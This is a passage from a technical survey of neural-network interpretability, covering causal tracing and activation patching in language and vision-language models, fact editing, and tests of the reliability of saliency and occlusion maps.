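"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". It then restores one activation at a time and plots the effects on a grid of layers and tokens.

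Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at the subject's last token in layer 15, regained 8.7 points, about 47% of the loss. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt in the last layers, but the effect in the middle layers was a new finding. Most of it came from the feed-forward steps. Restoring their outputs there regained up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

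Meng and colleagues checked the role of the feed-forward steps by restoring an activation while keeping the feed-forward outputs for the same token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring higher layers still worked. The signal from the lower layers therefore has to pass through feed-forward steps further up. They concluded that the middle feed-forward steps retrieve facts about the subject and that attention later copies these facts to the last token.

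### Tracing objects through two vision-language models

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, applied the same three runs to photographs. They selected 500 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and asked the models LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat whether an object was in the picture. The object was always there, and they measured the probability of "Yes". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the whole image.

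Instead of patching every position separately, they grouped the tokens into seven categories.

| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Early visual tokens | Visual tokens that come before the object |
| Object visual tokens | Visual tokens that show the object |
| Late visual tokens | Visual tokens that come after the object |
| Early text tokens | Text near the boundary between image and question |
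| Text object tokens | The object's name in the question |
| Late text tokens | Text late in the prompt |
| Last token | The end of the input |

In the example photograph, the first category contains 225 tokens, the second 36 and the third 225. The other 90 visual tokens are background patches that lie between the dog's rows in the sequence, so they belong to no category.

For each category, Li and colleagues restored the attention output, the feed-forward output or the full activation in one layer at a time. Seven categories, three component types and 32 layers make 672 patched runs per question.

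Restoring the attention output had a strong effect at the last token, concentrated in the middle of the model's 32 layers. Over 3,000 questions, the last token's average attention to the object's visual tokens and to the object's name also rose sharply around layer 15. Some attention at the last token has to matter, since no other step can bring information about the picture there, but the effect could have been spread over all the layers.

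The feed-forward outputs mattered at the object's visual tokens in the early layers, at the object's name in the middle layers, and at the last token in the deep layers. For the full activations, the visual tokens mattered most in layers 0 to 10 and the last token in layers 18 to 31. The model's design guarantees that the effect starts at the visual tokens and ends at the last token, so the new information is that the change happens between about layers 10 and 18. Li and colleagues also cite knockout experiments by Neo and colleagues, which indicated that models extract information about an object from its visual tokens in the middle to late layers.

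These results are less specific to objects than they may seem. Noise over the whole image damages the surroundings as well as the object, so a restored activation could raise the probability of "Yes" by restoring information about the kitchen rather than the refrigerator in it. Because every correct answer was "Yes", an activation that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" to any question would also have a high recovery. Repeating the tracing with questions about absent objects would separate these two effects.

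Li and colleagues then used the map to improve the models. At the last token, they chose the three attention layers and the three feed-forward layers with the highest recovery, and added their outputs, weighted by recovery, to the outputs of later layers. On the hardest part of POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 78.96% to 85.17%. Accuracy was 78.46% when they used only the first ten layers and 80.42% when they used only the last ten. Without the recovery weights it was 84.42%, so the weighting accounted for less than one percentage point of the improvement.

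### Replacing all the visual computation in a layer

In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) replaced activations with averages instead of values from a second run. For each layer, they averaged the attention and feed-forward outputs at the visual tokens over 100 examples, then gave every visual token that average. They computed a separate average for the text tokens. In one set of tests, they replaced more and more layers starting from the first, and in another they started from the last and worked backwards.

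In Qwen2.5-VL-3B and two sizes of LLaVA-NeXT, replacing the visual outputs in many of the early or late layers usually changed accuracy little, but accuracy fell sharply once the replacement reached the middle layers. In the Qwen model, the sensitive layers were roughly 14 to 21. Replacing the text outputs lowered accuracy at most depths.

This result is compatible with the importance of the early visual tokens in Li and colleagues' maps because the two experiments replace different things. Chowdhury and colleagues replaced only what attention and the feed-forward step add to the running sum in each layer, so each visual token kept the vector that the image encoder had supplied. Their result shows that a model can often work without the changes its early layers make to each visual token. It does not show that the model can work without the information those tokens already hold.

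Chowdhury and colleagues used this to save computation by skipping the visual calculations in layers that passed the test. At a nominal 3% tolerance for lost accuracy, their four models kept about 94% of their accuracy on average while using 55% less computation. Replacing activations with the average worked better than replacing them with zeros, random noise or the activation of a randomly chosen token.

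### Following paths through transcoders

Patching a cell shows that it matters but not what the layer computes there. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, tried to fill this gap in a model called Gemma 3-4B-IT. They trained a substitute for each layer's feed-forward step, called a transcoder:

features = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

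output = W_d × features + b_d

Here x is the input to the feed-forward step, and the transcoder is trained to match that step's output. Each transcoder has 40,960 features, of which only 64 can be active at a time, so a researcher can follow individual contributions from an image patch to a word in the caption. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient's estimate of how much its output direction would raise the word's score. Adding these contributions over features and layers gives a score for each patch.

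The scores rely on gradients, so they need a separate causal test. Damianos and colleagues zeroed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how far the word's probability fell. In their examples, the probability fell further than when they chose the patches with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the activations themselves instead of the step from input to output.

As a control, they paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Zeroing the ten highest-scoring patches then had almost no effect, so the model can answer such questions without those patches. But removing any other ten would probably have had just as little effect. Removing ten random patches in the captioning task would be a better test of whether the scores identify the right ones.

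They also used the shapes of the traced paths to predict whether an answer described something that wasn't in the picture. With 100 such answers and 50 correct ones, their classifier scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paths contain some information about errors, but the evidence comes from one model and a small sample.

### How the damage and the measure change the map

One objection to patching is that two reasonable versions of the experiment can give different maps. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One was to add random noise, as Meng and colleagues did, and the other was to swap the subject for a similar one, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum is in". When they restored the feed-forward steps in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps.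 The site that Meng and colleagues found therefore stands out much less when the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's internal mechanisms as well as removing information. They tested this in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". In clean runs, the heads that copy the name gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. With a swapped name, the same pattern appeared with the roles reversed. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that direct this attention gave a recovery of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise.

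A photograph covered in noise could disrupt a vision-language model in the same way. A swap would instead use a second natural photograph with a different object. Li and colleagues mention an earlier method, NOTICE, that uses pairs of images with different meanings, but it examined text tokens, not visual ones.

The result also depends on how the response is measured. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, the score of the correct answer minus the score of a wrong one, both taken before softmax. Suppose the model can only say "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is 0.999 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.9 in the patched run. The recovery is 0.88 by probability but only 0.43 by logit difference, because moving from 0.9 to 0.999 takes a large change in the scores.

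In the factual prompts with swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The probability map therefore has a single bright position, while the logit-difference map has two regions of similar brightness. Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer. If the corrupted run gives that answer a probability of 0.03, no patch can lower it by more than 0.03.

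Restoring several neighbouring layers together, as Meng and colleagues did for the feed-forward steps, also raises the peaks. In Zhang and Nanda's tests with noise, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend using swaps where possible, measuring logit differences, and patching one layer at a time first. Li and colleagues patched one layer at a time but used noise and probability, so their study would be worth repeating with paired photographs and logit differences.

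### When other components compensate

A network may also respond to an ablation by using a different component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite work by McGrath and colleagues showing that normally inactive parts of a language model can take over when a researcher ablates another part. The model then still gives the same answer, so the ablated component appears unimportant even though the model relied on it in the normal run.

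Researchers can look for a backup by both ablating and restoring the component. If restoring it brings back much of the answer but ablating it has little effect, something else can probably do the same job. They can also ablate the component and its suspected backup together.

Chowdhury and colleagues' results show why joint tests are important. They tested the early and late layers in separate sweeps, then replaced both groups together. With the tolerance set at 5%, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on POPE fell from 87.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The small validation set of 100 questions may have contributed to the drop, but accuracy would also fall this way if each group of layers could compensate for the loss of the other.

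### Patching one direction within a cell

Researchers sometimes want to know which part of a cell's 4,096 numbers carries the information. They can choose a direction v, a vector of length 1, and exchange only the component of the activation along it:

h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the activation from the other run. Makelov and colleagues showed that replacing h's component along one direction with that of h′ can change the answer in the expected way even when the network doesn't normally use that direction.

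Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x). The output is 2 × h₂ + h₃, so h₁ has no effect on it. In normal runs h₂ is always 0, and h₃ carries x to the output. Suppose x = 1 and we patch from a run with x = 3, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the output for x = 3, even though the patch left h₃ unchanged. It occurs because patching along this direction turns the difference in h₁ between the two runs into a change in h₂, which does affect the output.

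Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. An optimiser searched one feed-forward layer for the direction that best reversed the information about which name came first. Patching along it removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, yet patching the whole layer slightly strengthened that preference. When they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the effect dropped to 13.5%. A direction in the full activation, the running sum, passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Values above 100% mean that the model now prefers the wrong name.)

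In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also argue that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree partly about whether one direction really carries the information. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in their small example, rotating the coordinates used to describe the hidden activations makes the misleading direction the faithful one. They reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

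This problem matters less for the maps here, which are made by exchanging whole cells. Copying all the numbers in a cell gives it a state it had in another run, although the combination of that state with the other cells may still be new to the network.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues relied on this idea when they introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by altering the feed-forward weights in one layer. They took its success as support for their account of where facts are stored.

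Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing effect at a layer predicts how well an edit there works for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly, and measured the tracing effect at several layers. They then used ROME at each of those layers to try to make the model give a false answer. At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

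ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation, and it explained the most when the editing task used the same noisy input as the tracing.

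Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, while editing depends on where an intervention can override that information. They don't conclude that the traces are wrong, and they suggest that many layers could store a fact even if only some do. Makelov and colleagues offer a possible mechanism, showing that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit can therefore work by activating a normally inactive pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

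Hase and colleagues used the largest tracing effect across all tokens at each layer, so their main result is about layer rather than position. They credit tracing with revealing the role of the subject's last token, and ROME edits do work better on average at that token than at others.

For the same reason, Li and colleagues' improvement on POPE is only weak evidence for their map. Adding middle-layer outputs to later layers makes LLaVA-1.5-7B more accurate, but an intervention can help at a place the unaltered model doesn't rely on. Evidence that the model normally gathers information about an object in those layers has to come from the patched runs.

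## Does a heatmap describe the network or the way it was made?

Influence maps made from the input face a more basic doubt than causal traces do. Even a convincing heatmap, with a bright patch over the dog, might look much the same if the network had learned something else, or nothing at all. Since 2015, researchers have tested these heatmaps by damaging the network, damaging the pictures, and building cases where they know the right answer in advance.

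### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map describing a network should change when random numbers replace the network's weights, because the weights hold everything it has learned. They tested maps of Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. They randomised the network in 17 steps, from the output layer to the input, and made a new map after each step. In separate runs, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

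Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps but not the guided backpropagation maps, even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the backward pass. Its maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a fixed formula that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. After they randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. When they included the signs of the scores, the correlation between the old and new rankings fell to zero almost immediately.

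The difference arises because integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the gap between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, that gap is near 1 for a white dog and near 0.1 for a dark lawn. If the gradients are random and similar in size everywhere, the dog's scores are about ten times as large as the lawn's. A map of absolute scores therefore shows a dog, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

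The network's design can also make edges appear in a heatmap without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with one convolutional layer, whose units each cover three by three pixels, followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. Across a plain wall the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but at the edge of an object the pattern changes and so does the gradient.

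They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

Failing such a test is serious, because a map that ignores the weights can't help anyone find a fault in them. Passing shows much less, since a method that returned fresh random noise every time would also pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises the possibility that random weights make the network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Part of the change in a gradient map could then be extra noise.

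Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a classifier called HiT, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The low similarity supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also questioned the failures, finding that the outcome depends on the pictures. If a photograph contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map with that object's outline. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label, and they looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation and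 the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. A verdict on a method therefore seems to hold only for the kind of task and picture tested, though this result doesn't make guided backpropagation's maps for a randomised Inception v3 any more informative.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the order of randomisation, which starts at the output layer. When only that layer is random, the layers below still respond to the dog as strongly as before. A map that draws on their activations should still be bright over the dog, so some similarity to the original map in the early steps is not a fault in the method.

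### Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest

Another way to test a map is to act on it. If it ranks the regions of a picture correctly, destroying them in that order should lower the class score quickly. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a measure called the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = average over pictures of [ 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ ( f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ) ], with k running from 0 to L

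Here x₀ is the intact picture, xₖ is the picture with its k highest-ranked squares replaced, and L is the number of replacements. Suppose three replacements lower a score from 0.9 to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1. The drops from 0.9 are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average to an AOPC of 0.45. If a worse ranking of the same squares gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the AOPC is 0.30, although the picture ends up equally damaged.

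Samek and colleagues took 5,040 pictures from each of three collections and replaced 100 nine-by-nine-pixel squares in each picture with random values, destroying 15.7% of it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output score backward through the layers while preserving its total, had the highest AOPC. Gradient maps came last, and on one collection they did worse than a random order. The classifier for that collection was trained on a different one, and the researchers suspect that gradients are less reliable on pictures unlike the training data.

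An AOPC also depends on how the researcher destroys the squares. If the researcher replaces them with random values, the best first choice is the square whose replacement lowers the score most. An occlusion map that fills the same squares with random values measures exactly that drop, so it would start with an advantage over a map made with blur.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised a larger problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A network has never seen pictures full of holes, so its score may fall because the pictures are unfamiliar, even if the holes removed nothing important. To address this, they proposed ROAR (remove and retrain). They make a map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures, and measure its accuracy. A better map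 should lead to lower accuracy.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 after 90% of the pixels were removed. Each result is an average over five training runs. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on Birdsnap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.68 | 66.65 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 44.33 |
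| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.09 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, using gradients | 10.41 | 9.23 |

The three standard methods did worse than chance and worse than an edge detector. The methods in the last two rows compute 15 gradients, each on a noisy copy of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, left accuracy on Birdsnap at 65.02%, barely below the accuracy on intact pictures.

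The random order also shows why retraining matters. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of ImageNet pixels at random and did not retrain, accuracy fell to 0.5%. The retrained network reached 63.53% on images damaged the same way, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there. They also tested the worst possible ranking on a small artificial dataset with 16 features, removing the 12 uninformative features before the four informative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

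However, the retrained network isn't the one that produced the map. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore reveals more about which features matter in the dataset, while AOPC tests the particular network. Suppose that a classifier recognises dogs only by their noses, and a map correctly marks the nose in every picture. The retrained network could learn to use ears instead, so its accuracy would barely fall and the map would score poorly on ROAR despite describing the original network accurately.

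Smoothing may improve a ROAR result too. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs, and its own method, InputIBA, scored slightly below Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. The gap closed after the researchers smoothed the InputIBA maps. Smoothing gathers the removed pixels into larger holes without adding any information about the network. A network can predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours more easily than one in the middle of a large hole.

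The shape of the removed area may also help a network identify the object. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, note that a replaced patch can still affect a network's decision through its shape and location. If a ranking favours edges, the removed pixels may trace the outline of the dog, and a retrained network could learn to recognise outlines. This might partly explain why the edge detector and the gradient methods did worse than a random order.

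### Building a case with a known answer

Rao and colleagues avoided removal altogether. In the grid pointing game (GridPG), which they took from earlier work, four pictures of different classes form a two-by-two grid. The network classifies each picture alone with at least 99% confidence. The researcher then makes a map for one of the four classes and calculates

localisation = positive scores inside that class's picture / positive scores in the whole grid

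A map confined to the right picture scores 1, and a uniform map scores 0.25.

In Rao and colleagues' pixel-level maps, the gradient and integrated gradients put positive scores outside the correct picture nearly as often as inside it. Most methods improved at deeper layers, and at the last convolutional layer integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM. The same trend appeared in all seven networks tested. The main exception was LRP, which scored well at every depth, but only with carefully chosen settings.

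Much of Grad-CAM's reputation for locating objects comes from the layer where people use it. Researchers usually apply it to the last convolutional layer but compute gradient maps at the pixels, so they compare a method that traces the answer back through a few layers with one that traces it through the whole network. Grad-CAM localised objects poorly when applied to early layers.

This question applies to any set of heatmaps arranged by layer. If the bright patch over a dog becomes sharper from layer 5 to layer 20, the network may be separating the dog from its background. But the patch may also become sharper because the method has fewer layers left to trace through.

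A low GridPG score doesn't always mean the heatmap is wrong. The whole grid passes through the network at once, so a second dog in another corner can raise the network's score for the first dog's breed. Rao and colleagues devised DiFull to remove this ambiguity. It passes each of the four pictures through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own final classifier. The other three pictures then cannot influence that classifier's score, so any colour the heatmap puts on them is a mistake.

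Researchers put pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners and made heatmaps for a classifier connected only to the top-left picture. Gradient methods did almost perfectly, since the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to a disconnected picture is zero. Occlusion also did well, because hiding a disconnected picture doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM at the last layer highlighted both corners.

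Grad-CAM can highlight a picture that had no influence on the score. Suppose the input is a grid of four pictures, with one position for each, and a channel that responds to dogs has activations of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose also that only the first position affects the score, so the gradients are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 0.25 for the whole channel, then multiplies every activation by it. The map is 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, so half of its colour is on the fourth picture, which had no influence.

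DiFull detects only one kind of error, colouring pixels outside the correct picture. A map that coloured a single arbitrary pixel inside it would score 1, which is how gradient maps can do so well on DiFull and so badly on GridPG.

Rao and colleagues also found that blurring can change the ranking of methods. After they smoothed VGG19's integrated-gradients map of the pixels with a window 257 pixels wide, it localised better in GridPG than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Each of the four pictures was only 224 pixels wide, so a map blurred this much can show which picture mattered but little about where in it the evidence lies. Smoothing also helped a related method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, on the ordinary VGG19, but brought no systematic gain on a version with batch normalisation, which recentres activations between layers.

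### What stands in for a missing object

A grey square is itself an unusual object, so the drop on an occlusion map is the sum of two parts:

f(dog) − f(grey) = [ f(dog) − f(lawn) ] + [ f(lawn) − f(grey) ]

Here f(dog) is the network's response to the original photograph, f(lawn) is its response if the dog had never been there, and f(grey) is its response with the dog behind a grey square. If these are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the map shows a drop of 0.8, of which 0.5 comes from removing the dog and 0.3 from adding the square.

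*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls this distortion missingness bias and concludes that it interferes with finding faults in a model. It recommends transformers as one way to avoid the problem. A convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, but with a transformer a researcher can leave out the tokens for the dog instead of painting over them. In a vision-language model, the tokens have to be removed before the image encoder, which may otherwise copy information about the dog to other tokens. Even then, the gap left by the removed tokens has a shape, and a model that has always received 576 tokens may react to a shorter sequence.

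The choice of replacement decides which comparison the map makes.

| Replacement | What remains of the dog | What the replacement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Average grey | Nothing inside the square | A flat area with sharp edges |
| Blur | Colour and rough shape | An out-of-focus area |
| Random pixel values | Nothing inside the square | Strong fine texture |
| Inpainting | Nothing, unless the inpainting model restores it | Invented but plausible content |
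| Leaving out tokens | The outline of the gap | A shorter sequence |

Blurring gives a low score to any part of the dog that the network recognises by colour alone, because the colour survives. Random values may activate units that detect texture. Inpainting comes closest to f(lawn), but it adds a second model whose biases can affect the result. If a lead and a collar are visible at the edge of the hole, that model might paint in another dog. The response would then hardly fall, and the map would wrongly mark the original dog as unimportant.

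A replacement can also happen to match the object. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so the body of a black dog would be blank on the map even if the network relied on it alone.

The name of a perturbation can also be misleading. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) made influence maps for small classifiers in the same way as occlusion maps, but added random noise to a five-by-five-pixel window instead of covering it. They first rescaled the pixels so that 0 was the average colour, which made every darker pixel negative. After adding the noise, they clipped all values to the range from 0 to 1.

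Clipping therefore turned a dark pixel with a value of −1.2 into 0, the average colour. A lighter pixel with a value of 0.6 stayed close to 0.6, because the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Butkus and colleagues explain that the clipping has more effect than the noise, so the procedure acts as a partial occlusion. It would largely erase a dark dog but leave much of a pale one almost unchanged.

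They compared the networks' maps and found that networks under heavy pressure to use few layers drew on evidence spread across the picture, while others concentrated on parts such as a dog's face. Every network received the same clipped pictures, so the comparison is more reliable than any single map. It could still mislead if shallow networks react differently than deeper ones to patches of average colour. These classifiers are sensitive to such patches. In a separate test, covering 20% of the picture with a grey square lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 67.7%, though that drop combines the effect of hiding evidence with a reaction to the square itself.

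### Limits that better maps cannot remove

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) concerns methods that are both complete and linear. Complete means, as before, that the scores add up to the change in response between the baseline and the picture. Linear means that if one network's response is the sum of two others', its map is the sum of their maps. Integrated gradients has both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient or occlusion with single squares, because they are not complete.

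It also assumes that the possible networks can behave differently near the picture and further from it. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) summarises this as a function with many linear pieces, which a large ReLU network computes.

Under these assumptions, one can pick any score for a pixel and any behaviour for small changes to that pixel, and some network will have both. For example, take an image with a single pixel whose value is 2, and a baseline of 0. Network A outputs half the pixel's value, so its response rises steadily from 0 to 1. Network B's response rises from 0 to 2 as the pixel goes from 0 to 1, then falls steadily, passing 1 when the pixel reaches 2. Both responses change by 1 overall, so any complete method gives the pixel a score of 1 in both networks. But brightening the pixel slightly raises A's response and lowers B's, so someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess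 which will happen.

The theorem shows that such networks exist, but not that training often produces them. It also applies only to conclusions drawn from the map alone. A researcher who wants to know how brightening a pixel would change the output can still compute the gradient or brighten the pixel.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, and a computer program has checked the proof. When features carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. For example, two networks may be trained in the same way from different random starts, and one may depend mostly on a dog's left eye and the other mostly on the right. A faithful ranking has to put the left eye first for one network and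 the right eye first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both.

This matters little to someone mapping a single finished network, because different networks should have different maps. But it does mean that one network's map may not hold for every network of that design. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scoring features separately fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups, which fits the earlier case of the two interchangeable eyes.

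### What would make a map trustworthy

A defender of influence maps can accept all of this and make a narrower claim. An occlusion map measures how far the probability of "dog" falls when average grey replaces a given square in this photograph. As a measurement of that drop, it is correct by construction. It becomes doubtful only when someone interprets it as showing where the network detects the dog.

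Narrow answers have been useful in practice. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier whose training pictures always showed wolves in snow and huskies without it. The classifier called huskies in snow wolves, and a map for one of these errors highlighted the snow. The researchers had planted this bias themselves, so they knew that the map was right. The paper also describes systems that detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs, where maps highlighted the edges of the image and other regions outside the lungs. In such cases the map gives researchers a reason to suspect a bias, which they can then confirm with new pictures.

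The same kind of experiment could test whether a particular map is trustworthy, using responses that weren't used to make the map and pictures with no artificial patch. Suppose a classifier identifies the toy dog in a photograph of a toy dog and a ball on a table, and its map assigns most of the influence to the dog and a little to the ball. A fixed camera can photograph the same table with both toys, with each one alone, and with neither. Comparing the network's responses to these four photographs shows how much the response actually drops when either toy or both are removed. Toys with detachable parts, such as a head or a tail, would extend the test to smaller regions, and a few dozen arrangements would show how well the map's scores predict the real drops.

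Two comparisons would show what the map describes. The first tests whether the map predicts the network's responses more accurately than an edge detector's ranking of the same regions. The second tests the map on another network with the same design and training pictures, but trained to name the ball. If the map predicts both networks' responses equally well, it describes the photographs or the procedure. If it predicts only its own network's responses, beats the edge detector, and ranks the regions in the same order with blur as with grey, a researcher has good grounds to trust it for photographs of that kind.

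## Does the object's information stay at the object's own positions?

Even if a map passes tests like these and shows a bright patch over a dog, the dog's tokens may not hold the network's information about the dog. In a vision-language model, attention in the image encoder can copy that information to any other patch, and attention in the language model can then copy it to later visual tokens or to the words of the question. Some experiments suggest that the information stays where it started, and others suggest that it moves. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers tested, because a dog's identity and its position relative to other objects seem to take different routes through the model.

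### Removing the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues tested two rival predictions. Joseph and Nanda (2024) had found that in an image classifier, late-layer activations at an object's location tend to align with the object's class, which suggests that the information stays at that location. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2024) had identified background tokens that have unusually long activation vectors and appear to store information about the whole image. If LLaVA-1.5 relied on these register tokens, it could still name the dog after losing all of the dog's own tokens.

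The researchers chose photographs that each contained one small example of the object. They kept a photograph only if the model named the object in the original and failed to name it when noise covered the object. This meant that guessing from the surroundings couldn't explain a correct answer. They then replaced some of the visual tokens entering the language model with an average taken over 50,000 other pictures, and counted how often a correct answer became wrong.

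| Tokens replaced | Average number | Object missing from the description (%) | "Yes, it is there" became "No" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens | 12.6 | 33 | 15 |
| Object tokens and a one-token border | 33.4 | 72 | 51 |
| Object tokens and a two-token border | 60 | 77 | 64 |
| Highest-ranked by integrated gradients | 40 | 49 | 36 |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5 | 0 |

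Ablating the object's tokens did far more damage than ablating three times as many random tokens. Also ablating a one-token border around the object more than doubled the damage, so the tokens just outside an object must hold information about it too. The border tokens may be able to substitute for the object tokens, so that the model lacks evidence only when both are ablated. Ablating the register tokens had little effect, although there were only about three of them per picture.

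The percentages for LLaVA-1.5 are imprecise because they probably come from only about 40 of the 4,318 photographs in the filtered collection. The results for object, border and register tokens equal 13, 28 and 2 out of 39. The pattern doesn't depend on this small sample, because it also appears in the yes-or-no results for LLaVA-Phi, a related model, which are consistent with a sample of 488. In those results, the loss rose from 28% to 86% when the one-token border was included.

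### Marking out a box

Schaumlöffel and colleagues asked models both what an object was and where it was. To locate the object, the model had to give the coordinates of a box around it. The researchers scored the overlap between this box and the correct one by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover. They then averaged the success rates at overlap thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

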